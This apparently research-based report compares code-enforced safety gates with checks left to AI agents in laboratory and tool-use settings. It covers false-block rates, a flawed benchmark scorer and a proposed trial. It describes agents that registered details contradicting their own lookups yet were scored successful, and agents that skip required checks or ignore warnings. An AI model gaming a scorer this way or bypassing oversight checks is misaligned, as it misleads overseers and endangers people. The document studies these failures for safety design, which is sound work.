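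Anand and colleagues examined the traces and found that the third benchmark's scorer is flawed. In its hospital tasks, the agent must look up details such as a patient's insurance status and then register the patient with the results. In 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 runs that the scorer counted as successful, the agent had registered details that didn't match its own lookups. With MENTOR's text advice, this never happened in a successful run, because a rule compared the registered details with the lookups. A lab agent could similarly make every required check and ignore the results.

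MENTOR still depends on a language model to turn free text, such as a tool's written reply, into labels that the rules can use. Qwen3 passed 80% of the video-game doctor tasks in all three attempts when GPT-4.1 did the labelling, but only 2% when Llama 3.1 did it. The 2% was far below the result with no guard, so fixed rules that receive bad information can be worse than no rules.

### How often a check blocks a good step

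The most direct drawback of enforcement is that it can block valid actions. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often this happens with shell commands, the typed instructions that many agents use to operate a computer. A program checked 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 that Althoubi had deliberately broken. It tested whether each command was well formed, whether the tool existed and whether the tool's help text listed the options used. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

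All the false alarms came from the check on options, because the lists extracted from the help text were incomplete. The other two checks were exact and caught half the errors. Incomplete data makes most hazard checkers miss hazards instead, because they pass a substance that isn't on the list.

Althoubi's remedy is to let the exact checks block commands and have the doubtful one only issue warnings. A small change to the check on options also cut its false alarms to 7.0%. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps, 20 of them hazardous, the original version would stop about 19 hazardous steps and 98 safe ones. The revised version would block ten hazardous steps and no safe ones, and warn about nine more hazardous steps and 69 safe ones. The agent could still run those nine hazardous steps if it ignored the warnings.

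These rates come from artificial errors, and Althoubi didn't test the program inside a running agent. The program also checks only that a command can run, so a valid command to delete the wrong folder would pass.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* reports that its gate wrongly blocked 6 safe tasks for every 100 unsafe tasks it correctly blocked. GPT-4o and Gemini, acting as judges, caught as many unsafe tasks but wrongly blocked 40 and 73 safe tasks for every 100 they caught. All three rates would be higher in a laboratory where unsafe steps are rare.

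### Training the model to follow the procedure

If training could make a model follow procedures reliably, a laboratory could avoid many of these drawbacks. Elkoussy and Perez's training of Qwen3-4B is the best evidence for this approach. On two patterns of steps left out of the training, accuracy rose 38.5 points, from 7.7% to 46.2%, and compliance rose 17.5 points, from 0.628 to 0.803. When they gave the tools unfamiliar names, accuracy again rose by about 38 points and compliance by 12.5.

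Training has two advantages over a gate. It can teach a model to fulfil duties that have no deadline before the end of the run, because the reward covers the whole trace. It can also reduce the number of calls the agent makes. On the full set of tasks, the trained model made about nine calls per task instead of 50, whereas block-and-warn usually added calls.

The trained model was still far from dependable. On the unfamiliar patterns, it broke about a fifth of the rules by weight. On one type of task with nested loops, the share of correct answers fell from six in seven to one in seven. The untrained model had mostly passed those tasks by giving up early without breaking many rules, while the trained model attempted the full procedure and failed.

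Even if a model did much better, its reliability would still be a probability that the laboratory has to measure. To be 95% confident that a model skips fewer than one required check in 1,000, a laboratory would need about 3,000 checks in a row without a skip, on tasks like its real ones. It would have to repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompt or the tools. With a gate, an engineer can confirm that the check runs by inspecting the code and the wiring, and only the checker's accuracy needs this kind of testing.

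Elkoussy and Perez didn't run the trained model under enforcement, so there is no direct comparison of the two remedies. They should work well together, since a model that proposes fewer forbidden steps will trigger fewer blocks.

### The case for leaving the choice to the model

A serious argument for letting capable models decide for themselves when to check is that, as models improve, nearly every block becomes a mistake. In the earlier example, with 20 hazardous steps in 1,000, the gate made 18 correct blocks and 49 mistaken ones. If a better agent proposed only two hazardous steps, the same gate would make about two correct blocks and 50 mistaken ones. People may then start to approve everything or switch the gate off. Qwen3.5-397B fits this pattern, since it had the best unaided accuracy of the seven models and lost 15 points under block-and-warn.

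A model can also use context that a rule doesn't account for, as EAA's microscope agent did when it rightly repeated a scan. Stalling an experiment has drawbacks too, because a sample may spoil while the agent tries to satisfy a safety check.

Checking a step disrupts an experiment much less than blocking it. Althoubi's program took a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command, so needless checks of that kind add almost no delay. Only false blocks cause serious disruption, and a laboratory can reduce them by issuing warnings instead in doubtful cases. Guidance like MENTOR's also prevents some stalls.

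The appeal to context is weakest when the model is confident and wrong, as in the false cancellation story, where the context misled it. Stronger models also still propose forbidden steps. The airline gates blocked at least one call in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs. In *SciTrace* (2026), a check on a science agent's sequence of steps changed which calls ran without much changing which calls the agent proposed. Biology and chemistry tools made up 22.1% of the proposed calls, almost the same share as in a comparison system, but 19.8% of the calls that ran.

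The rest of the disagreement is about how bad the hazards are. With the earlier illustrative values, a model-chosen check stops about 65% of hazardous steps and a full gate stops 90%. For the better agent, the gate would prevent about half an extra hazardous step per 1,000 steps but cause 14 more false blocks. That is 28 false blocks for each extra hazard prevented, which is worth accepting to prevent a toxic release but not to prevent spilled dye. It therefore makes sense to enforce rules against severe or irreversible harm, and to use warnings for rules about procedure and the quality of results.

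### The missing laboratory trial

No published study appears to have directly compared model-chosen and hard-wired checks in a laboratory. The closest comparison is a simulated pouring test in *LabGuard*, where the full safety layer raised task success but made runs about 14% longer. That test used a weak robot policy, so it can't show how a capable model would perform if given written instructions to run checks. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* also notes that it is unclear how different safeguards should work together in one laboratory.

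Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the continuously monitored gate for self-driving laboratories, plan to compare runs with the gate on and off. For safety, the comparison would use only simulation or real controllers connected to a simulated environment, and any physical interlocks would stay on. The team would introduce faults such as slipped grips, overheating and lost messages. They would then measure rule violations, hazardous actions intercepted, normal actions wrongly blocked, the time taken to reach a safe state and the effect on throughput. The comparison would be a valuable test of the gate, but it doesn't include a prompted check.

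A trial that did would keep the model, the hazard checker and the tasks the same, and vary only these conditions:

| Design | Who runs the check | What happens after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Optional tool | The model, if it chooses | The model decides |
| Prompted check | The model, on written orders | The model decides |
| Automatic lookup | Code, on every step | The model decides |
| Gate | Code, on every step | Code blocks the step |
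| Gate with guidance | Code, on every step | Code blocks the step and suggests a permitted one |

The automatic lookup separates skipped checks from ignored warnings. If it did nearly as well as the gate, the main problem with prompted checks would be that models skip them. If it did little better than the prompted check, the main problem would be that models ignore the warnings.

Each hazardous task should have a harmless version that differs only in one substance or amount, so that the trial measures false blocks as well as missed hazards. The trial should also include obscure hazards and runs in which the checker fails. Chemists who haven't seen the gate's rules should decide which steps are hazardous, since scoring by those rules would miss any hazard they don't cover. The results should report the number of hazardous steps that ran and the number of tasks left unfinished separately,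 because a single compliance score would combine them.

If the prompted check stopped 65% of hazardous steps and the gate 90%, about 40 hazardous tasks per design would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall in completed tasks from 70% to 65% would take nearly 1,400 tasks per design, or somewhat fewer if every design ran the same tasks. A small trial could therefore confirm that a gate improves safety but fail to detect that it leaves more experiments unfinished.
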